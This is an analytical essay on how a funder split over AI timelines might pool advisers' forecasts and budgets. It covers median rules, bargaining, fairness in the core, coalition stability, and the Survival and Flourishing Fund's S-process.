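*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies forecasters who also care about the decision. In its example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a rented banquet hall if rain is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so she has a reason to overstate the chance of rain.

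The short camp has a much larger stake in the decision than the forecaster does. Reporting 100% instead of 80% worsens its expected Brier score only from 0.16 to 0.20. In return, it gets a split it values as much as $87M spent its own way, instead of $77M. If it valued a bonus as much as money for projects, the funder would have to pay about $250M per point of Brier score to make honesty worthwhile. A smaller bonus would reduce the exaggeration but not end it, because a slight exaggeration barely affects the expected score. Reporting 81%, for example, worsens it by 0.0001 and moves half a million dollars.

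Boutilier proposes paying the expert for what she loses from the decision, so that the payment and her interest in the decision together act like a proper scoring rule. The mayor would compensate the forecaster whenever the ceremony took place in the park. This works fully only if the mayor knows exactly how much the forecaster cares. If he knows roughly, he can limit how far she will misreport. A funder using this scheme would pay advisers when its decisions went against their preferences, which would give them a strong incentive to exaggerate how much they minded.

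A bonus for an accurate timeline would come too late, as would winnings from a bet that pays out when AI arrives. The funder can instead give advisers more influence over later budgets when they accurately forecast questions that resolve sooner. In the test of AI's research ability, the short camp believes AI has a 60% chance of passing. If it reports 60%, it expects to end up with 58% of the weight. If it reports 95%, it expects only 52%, because a fail would cut its weight to 6%. Its expected weight is highest if it reports 56%, which is close to its real belief.

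The incentive to report honestly is weaker when a camp has little weight to lose. With a starting weight of 10%, the short camp would expect a weight of 17% if it reported honestly and 21% if it claimed to be certain, so exaggerating would be worth the risk. The short camp also places little value on influence over budgets after 2030, so the reward for honesty would have to come in the budgets for 2028 to 2030.

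### Median rules

If a funder uses the median of its advisers' numbers, advisers gain nothing by exaggerating, because an adviser whose number is already above the median can't change the median by going higher. But a plain median ignores minorities. If three of five advisers want $80M for fast projects and two want $10M, the median is $80M.

The economist Hervé Moulin showed how to add fixed votes, known as phantoms, without giving anyone a reason to lie. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) proves that for two kinds of project, only one placement of the phantoms also makes the rule proportional, meaning that if everyone wants all the money to go to one project or the other, each project gets a share equal to its share of supporters. That placement uses one more phantom than there are advisers, spaced evenly from zero to the whole budget. With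 five advisers, the phantoms are at $0M, $20M, $40M, $60M, $80M and $100M, and fast projects get $60M instead of $80M.

With two camps, the phantoms are at $0M, $50M and $100M. The median of these and the camps' honest reports of $80M and $10M is $50M. Averaging gives the same amount when both camps exaggerate, and with equal weights the two results always match, however many advisers there are. Because the median rule gets there with honest reports, the funder learns its advisers' real credences, but it can't use them to adjust the split without giving advisers a reason to lie again.

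With three or more kinds of project, the medians may not add up to the budget. Freeman and colleagues solve this by starting all the phantoms at zero and raising them until the medians do add up. In their "independent markets" version, the phantoms stay evenly spaced as they rise. Suppose the funder had separate projects for 2031–2040 and for later years, and each camp wanted to spend in proportion to its credences. The phantoms would stop at $0M, $45M and $90M, and the three kinds of project would get $45M, $10M and $45M, the same as under the linear pool with honest reports. But fast projects would get $5M less than when all the slow projects counted as one kind, so the camps could argue about the categories, as they could under the logarithmic pool.

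These rules for three or more projects guarantee honesty only if advisers judge a split by how many dollars it puts somewhere other than where they want them. Logarithmic returns don't fit this assumption, and *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) notes that the guarantee fails for some other preferences. *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 proof that no rule can always be truthful, proportional and Pareto-efficient. When camps have separate budgets and respond to each other's spending, no camp's money goes to a project that already has more than that camp wants it to have. The 2026 paper proves that no rule that treats all projects alike can guarantee this and also make honest reporting the best strategy in every case. Both conflicts disappear when there are only two kinds of project.

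Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategyproof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, designed median rules for combining whole forecasts of events too distant or catastrophic for paying forecasters for accuracy to work, such as volcanic eruptions and irreversible warming. To apply such a rule to AI timelines, the funder takes a median, for every date, of the advisers' probabilities that AI will have arrived by then. No adviser can move the result for any date closer to her own view by misreporting.

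The rules give odd results with only two camps. The proportional version, which uses evenly spaced phantoms, gives a 50% chance of arrival both by the end of 2030 and by the end of 2040. It therefore assigns no probability to arrival in 2031–2040, although both camps assign it 10%. Laraki and Varloot's other main rule avoids such gaps, but when one camp gives a higher probability of arrival by every date than the other, the result is just one camp's forecast. A funder with a dozen advisers spread between the extremes would get more sensible results.

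### Bluffing in negotiations and splitting camps

Camps can also gain by exaggerating when a funder bargains by formula. Under the Nash bargaining solution with a coin toss as the fallback, fast projects get $42M if both camps report honestly. Suppose the short camp instead claims a credence of 99%. If it won the toss, the funder would now have to put $99M into fast projects and $1M into slow ones. This makes the toss much worse for the long camp, so the formula gives fast projects about $66M. If the long camp responds by claiming 1%, fast projects get $50M again.

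It is harder to misrepresent the fallback when it is on record. Everyone can see, for example, that each camp has its own $50M, or that fast projects got $20M last year. A camp can still exaggerate how happy it would be to spend its money alone, and the funder can check that only by letting the talks fail.

Camps that exaggerate their differences when the funder averages their credences have a reason to understate them when they negotiate a loan. For the $10M loan, the Nash solution is a repayment of about $31M if both camps are honest. If the short camp pretends that its credence in early arrival is only 50%, the most it would repay appears to fall from $50M to $20M, and the Nash solution falls to about $16M. The long camp has a reason to seem less sure of late arrival than it is, since that raises the lowest repayment it appears to need. If the funder used one set of reported credences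 for both averaging and loans, a lie that helped a camp in one would hurt it in the other. Camps that misstate their credences too much can also lose the loan altogether, for instance if the short camp says it can't repay more than $20M and the long camp insists on $25M.

A camp can also gain by splitting. If the funder gives every camp equal weight and the short camp splits into two camps with the same beliefs, the honest linear pool rises from 45% to 57%. If everyone exaggerates, fast projects get $67M instead of $50M. With four short camps and one long camp, fast projects would get the full $80M that the short camps want. Splitting also helps the short camp under bargaining, where a third camp in the lottery moves the Nash solution from $42M to about $56M. The long camp would presumably split as well, leaving the funder with many camps and no more information.

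The remedy is to fix the total weight behind each view before camps form, so that a camp that splits has to divide its existing share. Renault and Trannoy show that moving weight between voters on the same side of the outcome then changes nothing. *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority* similarly argues for dividing money in proportion to trust, because the boundaries between groups then no longer matter. Those boundaries matter a great deal under majority rule, and Garrabrant suspects that much of what people call politics is a fight over them. The funder still has to decide whether a new camp holds a new view. It could ask whether the camp's predictions for the next year differ from those of the camp it split from.

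### Evidence that people misreport

People exaggerate in laboratory experiments when doing so earns them more money. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, had 120 people vote in groups of five on how to divide 100 units of money among three projects. Each participant was assigned an ideal split and earned more the closer the result came to it. When the result was the average of the votes, about 6% of votes were honest. Participants quickly learned to exaggerate. Among those who didn't know the others' ideals, the honest share fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth.

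Another set of groups used medians, scaled up or down to fit the budget. Honesty rose only to 19%, often because a participant's vote made no difference, so she could report anything. Scaling also makes the rule open to manipulation. In one setting, a participant who wanted a split of 20, 20 and 60 could get it by voting for 35, 35 and 30, but nobody discovered this. The median groups still earned more on average. Median rules may therefore be useful even if they don't make people honest, though the participants were strangers playing for a few euros, with no shared purpose or reputation to lose.

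There is little evidence from real institutions. The closest case is the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, where all members submit inflation forecasts but only some vote. Tillmann (2011), in *Strategic forecasting on the FOMC*, found that non-voters who favoured higher interest rates forecast higher inflation than the consensus, and that those who favoured lower rates forecast lower inflation. They may have used their forecasts to influence a decision they could not vote on.

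Honest forecasts can also produce such a pattern. Schultefrankenfeld (2017), in *Appropriate Monetary Policy and Forecast Disagreement at the FOMC*, found that voting members who wanted higher rates than the majority also forecast higher inflation. Someone who honestly expects inflation will want higher rates, just as someone who honestly expects AI by 2030 will want more fast projects. Tillmann's result is more suspicious because it compares non-voters with voters, but it doesn't show what any member believed.

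Advisers may also misreport in the other direction. *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) warns that experts with a reputation to protect may report something close to the likely consensus. A funder's advisers may therefore disagree even if they all report similar credences.

Evidence from grant review is more encouraging. The Volkswagen Foundation tried letting applicants review rival proposals in the same funding round, which gave them a reason to mark rivals unfairly low. Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues (2025), in *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?*, report that such marking did not appear to be widespread. The foundation also discarded outlying scores, so a very low mark was less likely to have an effect. Discarding outliers would not help a funder with two camps, because each camp would see the other's number as the outlier.

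As another safeguard, Benson Marshall and colleagues suggest dividing the applicants into two pools and having each pool review only the other's proposals. Timeline advisers are harder to separate from their interests, since a forecast for 2030 affects every grant. But the funder could get some of its forecasts from people who will receive none of the money, and look more closely at any adviser whose credence differs from theirs by much more than her stated reasons explain.

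## Which method keeps the coalition together

Accurate forecasts are of little use to a funder if its donors and advisers leave. Co-donors can withdraw their money if they dislike how the funder spends it. Staff can resign, or stay and put little effort into grants they don't believe in.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has to keep both its donors and its staff. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, its largest funding partner. It also competes for staff with AI companies, where some candidates think they could do about as much good while earning millions of dollars a year.

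Suppose each camp in the example supplies $50M of the $100M, and returns are constant. As before, the linear pool puts everything into slow projects. The short camp thinks there is an 80% chance that all the money will achieve nothing. If a million dollars on the right kind of project achieves one unit of good, the short camp expects 20 units from the plan. It could instead withdraw its $50M, spend it on fast projects and expect 40 units from that money alone. A staff adviser in the short camp has no $50M to withdraw, but she has the same low opinion of the plan. The long camp could compensate the short camp only by paying for some fast projects, and the money would then no longer all go to slow ones.

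### Fair shares and the core

*Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) starts from the idea that each of n members owns 1/n of the group's decisions. If a club has ten members who are free at different times, each should be able to attend at least a tenth of the meetings, a condition called individual fair share. *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (Kroer and Peters, 2025) uses a version for donors who give different amounts and like some projects more than others. Each donor should value the plan at least as much as the best plan she could fund with her own contribution.

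With constant returns, and judging by its own credences, the short camp would expect 40 units from spending its own $50M, and the long camp would expect 45 from spending its own. Both camps get at least this fair share if fast projects receive between $33M and $56M. The linear pool gives fast projects nothing, so it fails the test badly.

*The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (Fain, Goel and Munagala, 2016) defines a plan as being in the core if no group of members could use its share of the budget on a plan that all of them prefer. If returns are constant, 99 of 100 voters care only about one project, and the last voter cares only about another, the only plan in the core splits the money 99 to 1. Majority rule would give the last voter nothing, and would also give nothing to a minority of 49.

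If returns are logarithmic, the linear pool easily gives each camp its fair share, which is the value it could get from spending $50M its own way. Each camp considers the pool's split at least as good as $75M spent its own way. Any split that gives fast projects between about $24M and $66M would meet the fair-share standard. Whether pooling treats a camp unfairly therefore depends largely on how fast returns diminish.

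Fain and colleagues also looked at real city budget votes from a platform run at Stanford. The plans in the core were the same as the plans that maximised the voters' total satisfaction, so simple approval voting had been fair to minorities even though it wasn't designed to be. But each project had a fixed cost, so the money had to be spread over several projects. A funder choosing between two large fields, each able to absorb its whole budget, doesn't have that constraint to protect its minority.

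### What the Nash product rule promises donors

A funder with co-donors needs them to contribute. *Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) opens with an Italian scheme that lets taxpayers direct 0.5% of their income tax to an organisation of their choice. More than 10 million people took part in 2017. If the government had given all the money to the most popular organisation, supporters of the others would have had little reason to take part.

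Brandl and colleagues study the Nash product rule, which picks the plan that maximises the product of the donors' values, each raised to the power of that donor's contribution. It resembles the Nash bargaining solution, but measures each donor's gain relative to no spending.

In one example, two donors give $1 each. The first gets 1 unit of good per dollar from project A and nothing from project B. The second gets 1 unit per dollar from A and 3 from B. Maximising the total would put both dollars into B, and the first donor would wish she had kept hers. The Nash product rule puts $1.50 into A and $0.50 into B. In effect, the first donor pays only for A, and the second splits her dollar evenly between A and B.

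Their main result is that under this rule, when a donor contributes another dollar, spending on projects that she thinks have any value rises by at least a dollar. The proof assumes constant returns and that the funder knows what each donor wants. The second assumption can fail if donors exaggerate, which is also a problem for averaging.

This promise gives timeline camps almost no protection, even if they are honest. Each camp thinks both kinds of project have at least a 10% chance of being useful, so every dollar the funder spends counts as going to something the camp values. The funder could spend the short-timelines camp's money on slow projects and still keep the promise.

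The short camp would want a stronger guarantee, that giving to the pool does at least as much good as giving directly to its favourite projects. Brandl and colleagues prove that no Pareto-efficient rule can guarantee this in general once there are three donors and four projects. Suppose three donors have $1 each. Each has a favourite project worth 1.6 units per dollar to her and nothing to the others, and all three get 1 unit per dollar from a shared project. Any two donors gain if they both move money from their favourites to the shared project, so an efficient rule funds at most one favourite.

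Once the first two donors have joined, at least $1.60 has to go to the shared project to satisfy the one whose favourite is unfunded. The third donor already gets 1.6 units from that without paying. She should gain another 1.6 by joining, for a total of 3.2. If her favourite is also unfunded, the shared project would need $3.20, but the three donors have only $3.

The invented funder has a similar problem when returns are constant. The Nash product rule gives fast projects about $40M. This split is worth 44 units to the short camp and 58 to the long camp, both above their fair shares. But if each camp kept its $50M and funded its own favourite, each would expect 50 units from the total spending, so the short camp would rather stay out of the bargain.

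With logarithmic returns, the Nash product rule and the linear pool give the same plan. Multiplying the logarithms themselves would make the result depend on whether the funder counts in dollars or in millions. The funder can avoid this by using the equivalent formula x^p (100 − x)^(1 − p) for each camp's value. The product for the two camps is then

x^0.8 (100 − x)^0.2 × x^0.1 (100 − x)^0.9 = x^0.9 (100 − x)^1.1,

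which is highest at x = 45. Fain and colleagues show that for preferences of this kind the rule always picks a plan in the core. A linear pool weighted by contributions therefore always passes the test when returns are logarithmic.

The same plan is also a Lindahl equilibrium, meaning that there are personal prices at which every member would choose it. Suppose the short camp pays 89 cents of each dollar spent on fast projects and 18 cents of each dollar spent on slow ones, and the long camp pays the rest. With $50M each, both camps would then choose $45M for fast projects and $55M for slow ones. The funder could show the short camp that $40M of its money had gone to fast projects and $10M to slow ones, as it wanted.

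These results change when projects can absorb only a limited amount of money, which is common among charities. Kroer and Peters show that the Nash product rule then loses its fairness guarantee, while the Lindahl equilibrium keeps it, and they give an efficient way to compute one. Donors' preferences matter too. *Coordinating Charitable Donations* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule under which no group of donors gains by redirecting its money or by lying. But the rule is for donors who judge a plan only by whichever charity falls furthest short of the balance they want. The short camp doesn't judge plans that way, because it would accept less for slow projects if fast ones got enough in return.

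### What a camp would gain by leaving

The core makes leaving look worse than it usually is. Under this definition, as *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preference Domains* (2024) explains, a group has a reason to leave only if it would gain even when the remaining money went to the worst possible use. If the short camp left, the long camp would probably spend its $50M on slow projects, which the short camp thinks have a 20% chance of being the right ones.

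With logarithmic returns and separate budgets, the two camps would spend $50M in total on each kind of project, as they did in the one-year game. The short camp prefers that to the linear pool's split, so it would leave. Every other efficient split is also worse for one of the camps. So if leaving carried no penalty, only the $50M split would keep both camps in the coalition.

But leaving does cost something, since a departing camp has to hire staff, find grants and build a reputation. If these costs come out of its $50M, the short camp stays when they are higher than the last column of this table:

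| How the funder decides | Returns | Fast projects | Cost of leaving that keeps the short camp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal budgets | Either | $50M | $0 |
| Linear pool | Logarithmic | $45M | $4M |
| Logarithmic pool, two periods | Logarithmic | $40M | $8M |
| Nash product rule | Constant | $40M | $8M |
| Linear pool | Constant | $0 | $38M |

A new organisation that has to spend $50M well could plausibly face a cost of $4M but not $38M, so pooling is unlikely to hold co-donors together if returns are nearly constant.

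Sometimes the long camp is the unhappy one. If the short camp had supplied only $20M and the linear pool weighted the camps by their contributions, fast projects would get $24M, compared with $20M if the camps separated. The long camp would then be the one with a reason to leave, unless leaving cost it more than about $2M.

Countries negotiating over climate have a similar problem, because each benefits from the others' emissions cuts whether or not it makes its own. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) models four countries that can join or leave an agreement. Without a cost of leaving, every scenario ends with an agreement between only two of them. With a high enough cost, all four join and stay. The cost has to be at least as large as the most any country would gain by leaving.

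Evidence makes the problem harder, because the most accurate methods move money away from whichever camp predicted badly. For instance, if AI passes the test of its research ability, a linear pool that weights each camp by how well it predicted gives fast projects $80M, far more than the long camp wants. If the long camp could still withdraw its $50M, it would do so unless leaving cost it more than about $24M. A funder that wants to use such weights should ask co-donors to commit their money before the results come in, while both camps still prefer this plan, though it can't bind its staff in the same way.

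A coalition that is hard to leave also has a drawback. An adviser who stays only because she has nowhere better to go may stop looking for good grants, and the funder might not notice for a year. If a public split would hurt both camps' shared reputation, each camp can threaten one to hold the other to a loan or a promise. But the same threat could also push the short-timelines camp away from the grants it thinks are best, such as a loud protest campaign, and towards ones that embarrass nobody.

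### Why stable budgets help people stay

In 2018, Open Philanthropy gave practical reasons for keeping budgets stable. A specialist knows most about a particular grant, while other people know most about the alternatives in other fields, so comparing every grant with every alternative would mean combining their knowledge each time. Open Philanthropy preferred to estimate roughly how good a field's opportunities were, set a fairly steady budget and leave most of the choices to the specialist. It also wanted to stay in a field long enough to use the contacts it had built and to honour implicit commitments to grantees. When it decided to change a budget, especially to cut one, it might spread the change over several years.

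A steady budget also helps the funder keep staff whose skills it may need later. With constant returns, a small change in the camps' weights can move the whole $100M to fast projects. If the funder had already let its short-camp staff go because they had no budget, nobody would be left to spend the money well. A token budget may not be enough to prevent this, since Open Philanthropy thought it might take about $20M a year to attract the best staff and grantees in some policy fields.

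An existing team can expand its grantmaking quickly. Coefficient Giving's letter says its technical AI safety team increased its grants from $46M in 2024 to $157M in 2025, after publishing a detailed call for proposals and changing how it approved grants. The letter also says that many of the best grants required staff to recruit a founder or practically create the organisation. Staff who have lost interest in a field are unlikely to do that.

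Separate portfolios can also let a funder keep acting on a minority view until evidence comes in. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, spent most of his time there on global health and wellbeing. He at first doubted that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, and for years he half expected AI progress to slow down. His colleagues had been making AI safety grants since 2015. In March 2026 he wrote that people with short timelines had made much more accurate predictions than he had. But this is one case, which the funder chose to tell, and the division was between causes rather than timelines.

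The main weakness of steady budgets is that they change slowly. If the funder took four years to raise spending on fast projects from $45M to $80M, it would finish around the time the short camp expects money to stop mattering.

### Why one forecast might hold the group together better

Separate budgets require the funder to assign advisers to camps, and many advisers fit in neither the short-timelines camp nor the long-timelines camp. If those are the only two camps, someone whose timeline is as broad as Ord's has to join people they disagree with or go without a budget.

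Camps can also discourage advisers from changing their minds. Suppose five advisers each bring $20M, and one of the three in the short camp lowers her credence in early arrival from 80% to 40%. Under the linear pool, fast projects lose $8M. Under camp budgets, they lose nothing if she stays in the short camp, but $20M if she takes her share to the long camp. The short camp would therefore have a reason to talk her out of moving, and the long camp a reason to recruit her, regardless of the evidence.

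How each camp makes its own decisions matters too. *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority* points out that a voting bloc has to be careful about whom it admits, because one newcomer can swing the whole bloc. A camp that divides its money in proportion to its members' credences has less to fear from a newcomer, so it can admit people with doubts.

A single forecast could also give everyone a stake in the result. Each of five equal advisers can see that moving her credence by 10 points moves $2M, and nobody has a separate budget to defend. An adviser may be more willing to support a grant that her credence helped decide. But an adviser at 80% may be less willing if she feels that the pooled 45% represents nobody's view.

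A growing budget makes either method easier for both camps to accept. After the evidence from AI progress, the linear pool raised the share for fast projects from 45% to 57%. On a fixed budget of $100M, that moves $12M from slow projects to fast ones. If the budget had grown to $130M in the meantime, fast projects would go from $45M to $74M and slow ones from $55M to $56M, so neither would be cut. Berger writes that some trade-offs between worldviews remain zero-sum, but that nearly every fund at Coefficient Giving has a larger budget in 2026.

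Coefficient Giving's current approach to AI falls between the two methods. It spreads its money across work that seems good in many possible futures, and it has a separate effort, led by Claire Zabel, to prepare for short timelines. This gives people who expect AI soon a place to work without making every adviser join a camp.

### Why people have left

Three of Coefficient Giving's longest-serving staff on AI strategy, Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, left in 2025. In his letter, Berger says there are now more places to do such work, including Forethought and METR, and doesn't attribute the departures to a dispute over timelines. Karnofsky had already left, and in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* he explained that his job no longer involved much grant-making.

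In *I'm never satisfied*, a former member of the AI team describes leaving after years of doubting whether their work there was useful enough. In their new job they had a close-knit team working on the same thing, which the old job had lacked. If that is common, a funder may keep more people by having them work closely together than by getting the budget split exactly right. Either camps or a project that includes advisers from both sides could provide that closeness.

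Public accounts are weak evidence about why people leave. The same author sent colleagues a sincere goodbye message about the value of their work, after discarding a first draft that gave a much bleaker reason for leaving. An adviser who resigned because her camp had lost its budget might write an equally friendly message. A funder would learn more by asking its current advisers what share of its grants they think is worth making.

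## A fund that uses both methods in the same round

A funder can give its advisers separate budgets and still spend part of the money by averaging their views. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn on grants, did this in 2024 and 2025. Most of the money goes to AI, which received about $29M of the $34.33M in 2025, while biosecurity received about $2.5M (*SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 2025).

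### How the S-process hands out money

The fund calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process", and calls its advisers recommenders. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender four times, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the core of the process has stayed the same since 2021, apart from a new preliminary stage for evaluating applications. A round works roughly like this:

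1. Organisations apply, and the recommenders read the applications and investigate some of them.
2. For each grant they assess, recommenders enter a curve showing how much good another dollar would do, given how much the organisation already has. In 2021 they set the value of the first dollar, the amount after which more money would be useless, and the shape of the line between those points.
3. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their curves.
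4. Tallinn enters similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.
5. A simulation hands out the money in small amounts, which were $1,000 in 2021. Each amount goes to the recommender Tallinn values most at that point, and then to the grant that recommender values most. The values fall along their curves, and the simulation repeats the step.
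6. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

A grant therefore needs only one keen recommender with money left. The fund intends this and says the process generally favours grants that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over grants that excite everyone.

Suppose the invented funder used this process with one recommender from each camp and trusted them equally. The two would take turns. When fast and slow projects have equal funding, the short camp values another dollar for fast projects four times as much as one for slow projects, while the long camp values another dollar for slow projects nine times as much as one for fast projects. So each kind of project ends up with $50M, as it did when camps with equal budgets responded to each other's spending.

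In 2021, recommenders could also assign money to "hold", which returned it to the funders for later rounds, so someone with long timelines could use this option to save. One recommender from that round thought that any of them, given the whole budget, would have returned a substantial part of it, because none saw enough good grants. Together they assigned almost all of the money to grants, and $9.6M went to charities.

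### The average as an extra recommender

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes a simulated adviser called the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which directs its own money alongside the real recommenders, using the average of all their curves.

Averaging the curves requires a common scale. The 2021 recommender pointed out that one person's numbers had no clear relation to another's, and that even one person's numbers were mostly a ranking. Some grants should have been worth hundreds of times as much as others, but nobody entered differences that large. The fund deals with the mismatch between people by weighting the curves so that each recommender has equal influence. The weighting doesn't restore the missing differences between grants, so the average probably understates how strongly some recommenders favour their best grants.

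Twelve people took part each year, in three groups called tracks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives the second year's totals:

| Source of the recommendation | Recommenders | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main Track | 6 | $11.78M | $14.97M |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $3.29M | $13.99M |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2.26M | $1.80M |
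| Synthetic Mean Recommender | (simulated) | $1.69M | $3.58M |
| Total, after rounding | 12 | $19.01M | $34.33M |

The average directed 9% of the money in 2024 and 10% in 2025, slightly more than a typical real recommender did. The other shares changed much more. The Freedom Track's share rose from 17% to 41%, although at least two of its three recommenders were the same in both years. Tallinn can therefore move money quickly towards advisers he trusts, but he uses his judgement to do this, not a formula that scores their past predictions.

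In the two-camp example, a share of 10% is enough to produce the linear pool's allocation. Suppose the invented funder gives each camp $45M and spends the other $10M by the average of their curves. The short camp puts its $45M into fast projects and the long camp puts its $45M into slow ones. Under the averaged curves, the best total for fast projects is $45M, which they already have, so the whole $10M goes to slow projects. Fast projects end up with $45M and slow projects with $55M, the same as under the linear pool. With the 9% share from 2024, fast projects would get $45.6M.

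If the average controls M million dollars and the camps share the rest equally, fast projects get whatever the linear pool would give them if that amount is between 50 − M/2 and 50 + M/2 million, and the nearer limit otherwise. Spending therefore responds to the advisers' beliefs more than under equal budgets. With $10M controlled by the average, if the long camp's credence in early arrival rose from 10% to 40%, fast projects would go from $45M to $55M, two thirds of the increase under the linear pool.

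The limits also prevent extreme results. With constant returns, the linear pool gives fast projects nothing, but here they would still get $45M.

Averaging the camps' values can also lead the fund to make grants that are neither camp's first choice. In the earlier choice between testing new models, training doctoral students and hiring a safety researcher, the short camp's recommender would fund testing first and the long camp's would fund students first. The averaged values put the researcher first, at 7 units compared with 4.5 for testing and 5.5 for students.

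### Which grants the average paid for

Some of the 2025 grants seem to fit this pattern:

| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $286,000 | $47,000 | $48,000 | $402,000 |
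| AI Futures Project | $1,530,000 | $361,000 | $0 | $144,000 |

Of the 88 grants listed for 2025, 30 were funded entirely by a single track. The average contributed to 31 grants and was the largest source for five. Three of those five, FAR AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Tarbell Center, received 42% of the money it directed.

The figures aren't enough to conclude that most recommenders liked the Centre for the Governance of AI and only a few liked the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An organisation may get $0 from the average simply because others have already given it enough. In the two-camp example, the average gives fast projects nothing, even though its curves support spending $45M on them, because the short camp has already funded them. The Freedom Track's $1.561M could have had the same effect.

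Conflicts of interest may have mattered too. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a Main Track recommender in 2025. In 2021, recommenders could not fund an organisation with which they had a conflict of interest. If that rule still applied in 2025, and the average counted a missing curve as zero, the institute's averaged value would have been lower whatever the other recommenders thought of it.

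Matching pledges, which an organisation receives only if it also raises donations elsewhere, complicate the comparison further. The Centre for the Governance of AI took $696,000 of its $756,000 as a matching pledge and agreed to raise $4 for every dollar from Tallinn. FAR AI accepted the same terms for $719,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund counts the impact of the outside donations when it evaluates such grants, which made both organisations look like better value. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had a pledge of $1,392,000 but needed to raise only $1 for each dollar.

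### What recommenders stand to gain

If two recommenders both like a grant, each would prefer the other to pay for it. Suppose each camp in the example has $50M, and both want a total of $10M to go to hiring safety researchers. If they are honest, each pays $5M and has $45M left for its favourite projects. If the short camp pretends to value the researchers less, the long camp pays the full $10M, and the short camp keeps $50M for fast projects.

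The 2021 recommender saw many opportunities of this kind. Near the end of the round, everyone could see roughly where the money would go and how changing their own numbers would redirect it. The recommender believed the whole group cooperated anyway. Anyone who blatantly pursued their own grants risked losing much of their allocation and not being invited back. In 2026, Mowshowitz still thought the fund was unusually good at getting people not to game the process. A funder with permanent staff may find this harder, since it can't leave one of the camps out of next year's round.

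Applicants also had an incentive to ask for a lot and have a plausible plan for spending it. By default in 2021, the value of each additional dollar fell in a straight line, reaching zero at the most an organisation could usefully spend. If a recommender believed that an organisation could use $1M, the dollar after its first $500,000 was still worth half as much as the first, but it was worth nothing if the organisation said it could use only $500,000.

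The process also gives little weight to opposition. If one recommender thinks a grant is harmful and another thinks it is weak, neither funds it, but a third still can. The 2021 recommender suggested allowing negative values, and also funding the grants most recommenders would choose before letting individuals direct money alone. The Synthetic Mean Recommender somewhat resembles the second suggestion, but it doesn't reliably screen out disputed grants. In 2025 at least two recommenders publicly disowned a grant to the company Ovelle Bio, which still received $667,000, including $108,000 from the Synthetic Mean Recommender.

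Lack of time may be a bigger problem than strategic behaviour. The fund expects recommenders to spend about 30 hours on a round, and in 2026 they had more than 200 applications after the first filter. Mowshowitz has sometimes spent several times the expected hours and still felt short of time. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, another 2026 recommender called the process slow and bad for applicants and recommenders, but guessed that its grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. The recommender made this guess before the fund had announced the year's grants.

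### The 2026 round and a version for several funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20–40M for 2026. It kept the three tracks and added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own recommenders and an expected $2–4M. If recommenders for animal welfare and for AI draw on separate pots, they don't have to weigh helping chickens against funding safety researchers, but they also have fewer chances to trade with each other.

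*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a new platform that extends the S-process to many funders. Each funder lists, in order, the projects or evaluators it would pay for, and no funder can block another's grant. Funders who want the same thing split the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, if two funders have equal budgets, and one wants to give a project up to $100,000 while the other would go to $150,000, they each pay $50,000 towards the first $100,000, and the second funder adds the remaining $50,000.

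The first round was planned at about $20M, including $10M from Tallinn if others matched it. Lightcone Commons has since decided those grants. Its two basic rules are that funders pay for what they value most and that they split shared costs. Neither rule involves averaging anyone's values. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, so they also have a financial reason to persuade funders to rely on them.

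### Why the grants say little about timelines

The S-process averages the values of grants, and a recommender's timeline is only one of many things that affect them. Mowshowitz complained that a single number for the value of another dollar had to reflect many conflicting considerations. Recommenders also differ about what matters. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks*, the Freedom and Fairness recommenders focus specifically on freedom and fairness. The Freedom Track's large grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute may have had nothing to do with when its recommenders expect transformative AI.

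No one appears to have checked whether grants chosen by the average turned out better than grants chosen by individuals. This would be hard because most grants the average supported also received money from a track. The average was the only source of money for three grants in 2024, worth $194,000 in total, and for none in 2025.

A funder divided over timelines faces a practical difficulty because two recommenders can enter the same value for different reasons. In the earlier table, the short camp values training doctoral students at 2 units because it sees a 20% chance that they will achieve 10. Another recommender might think late arrival is 90% likely but that the programme is badly run and would achieve only 2.2 units, which also gives a value of about 2.

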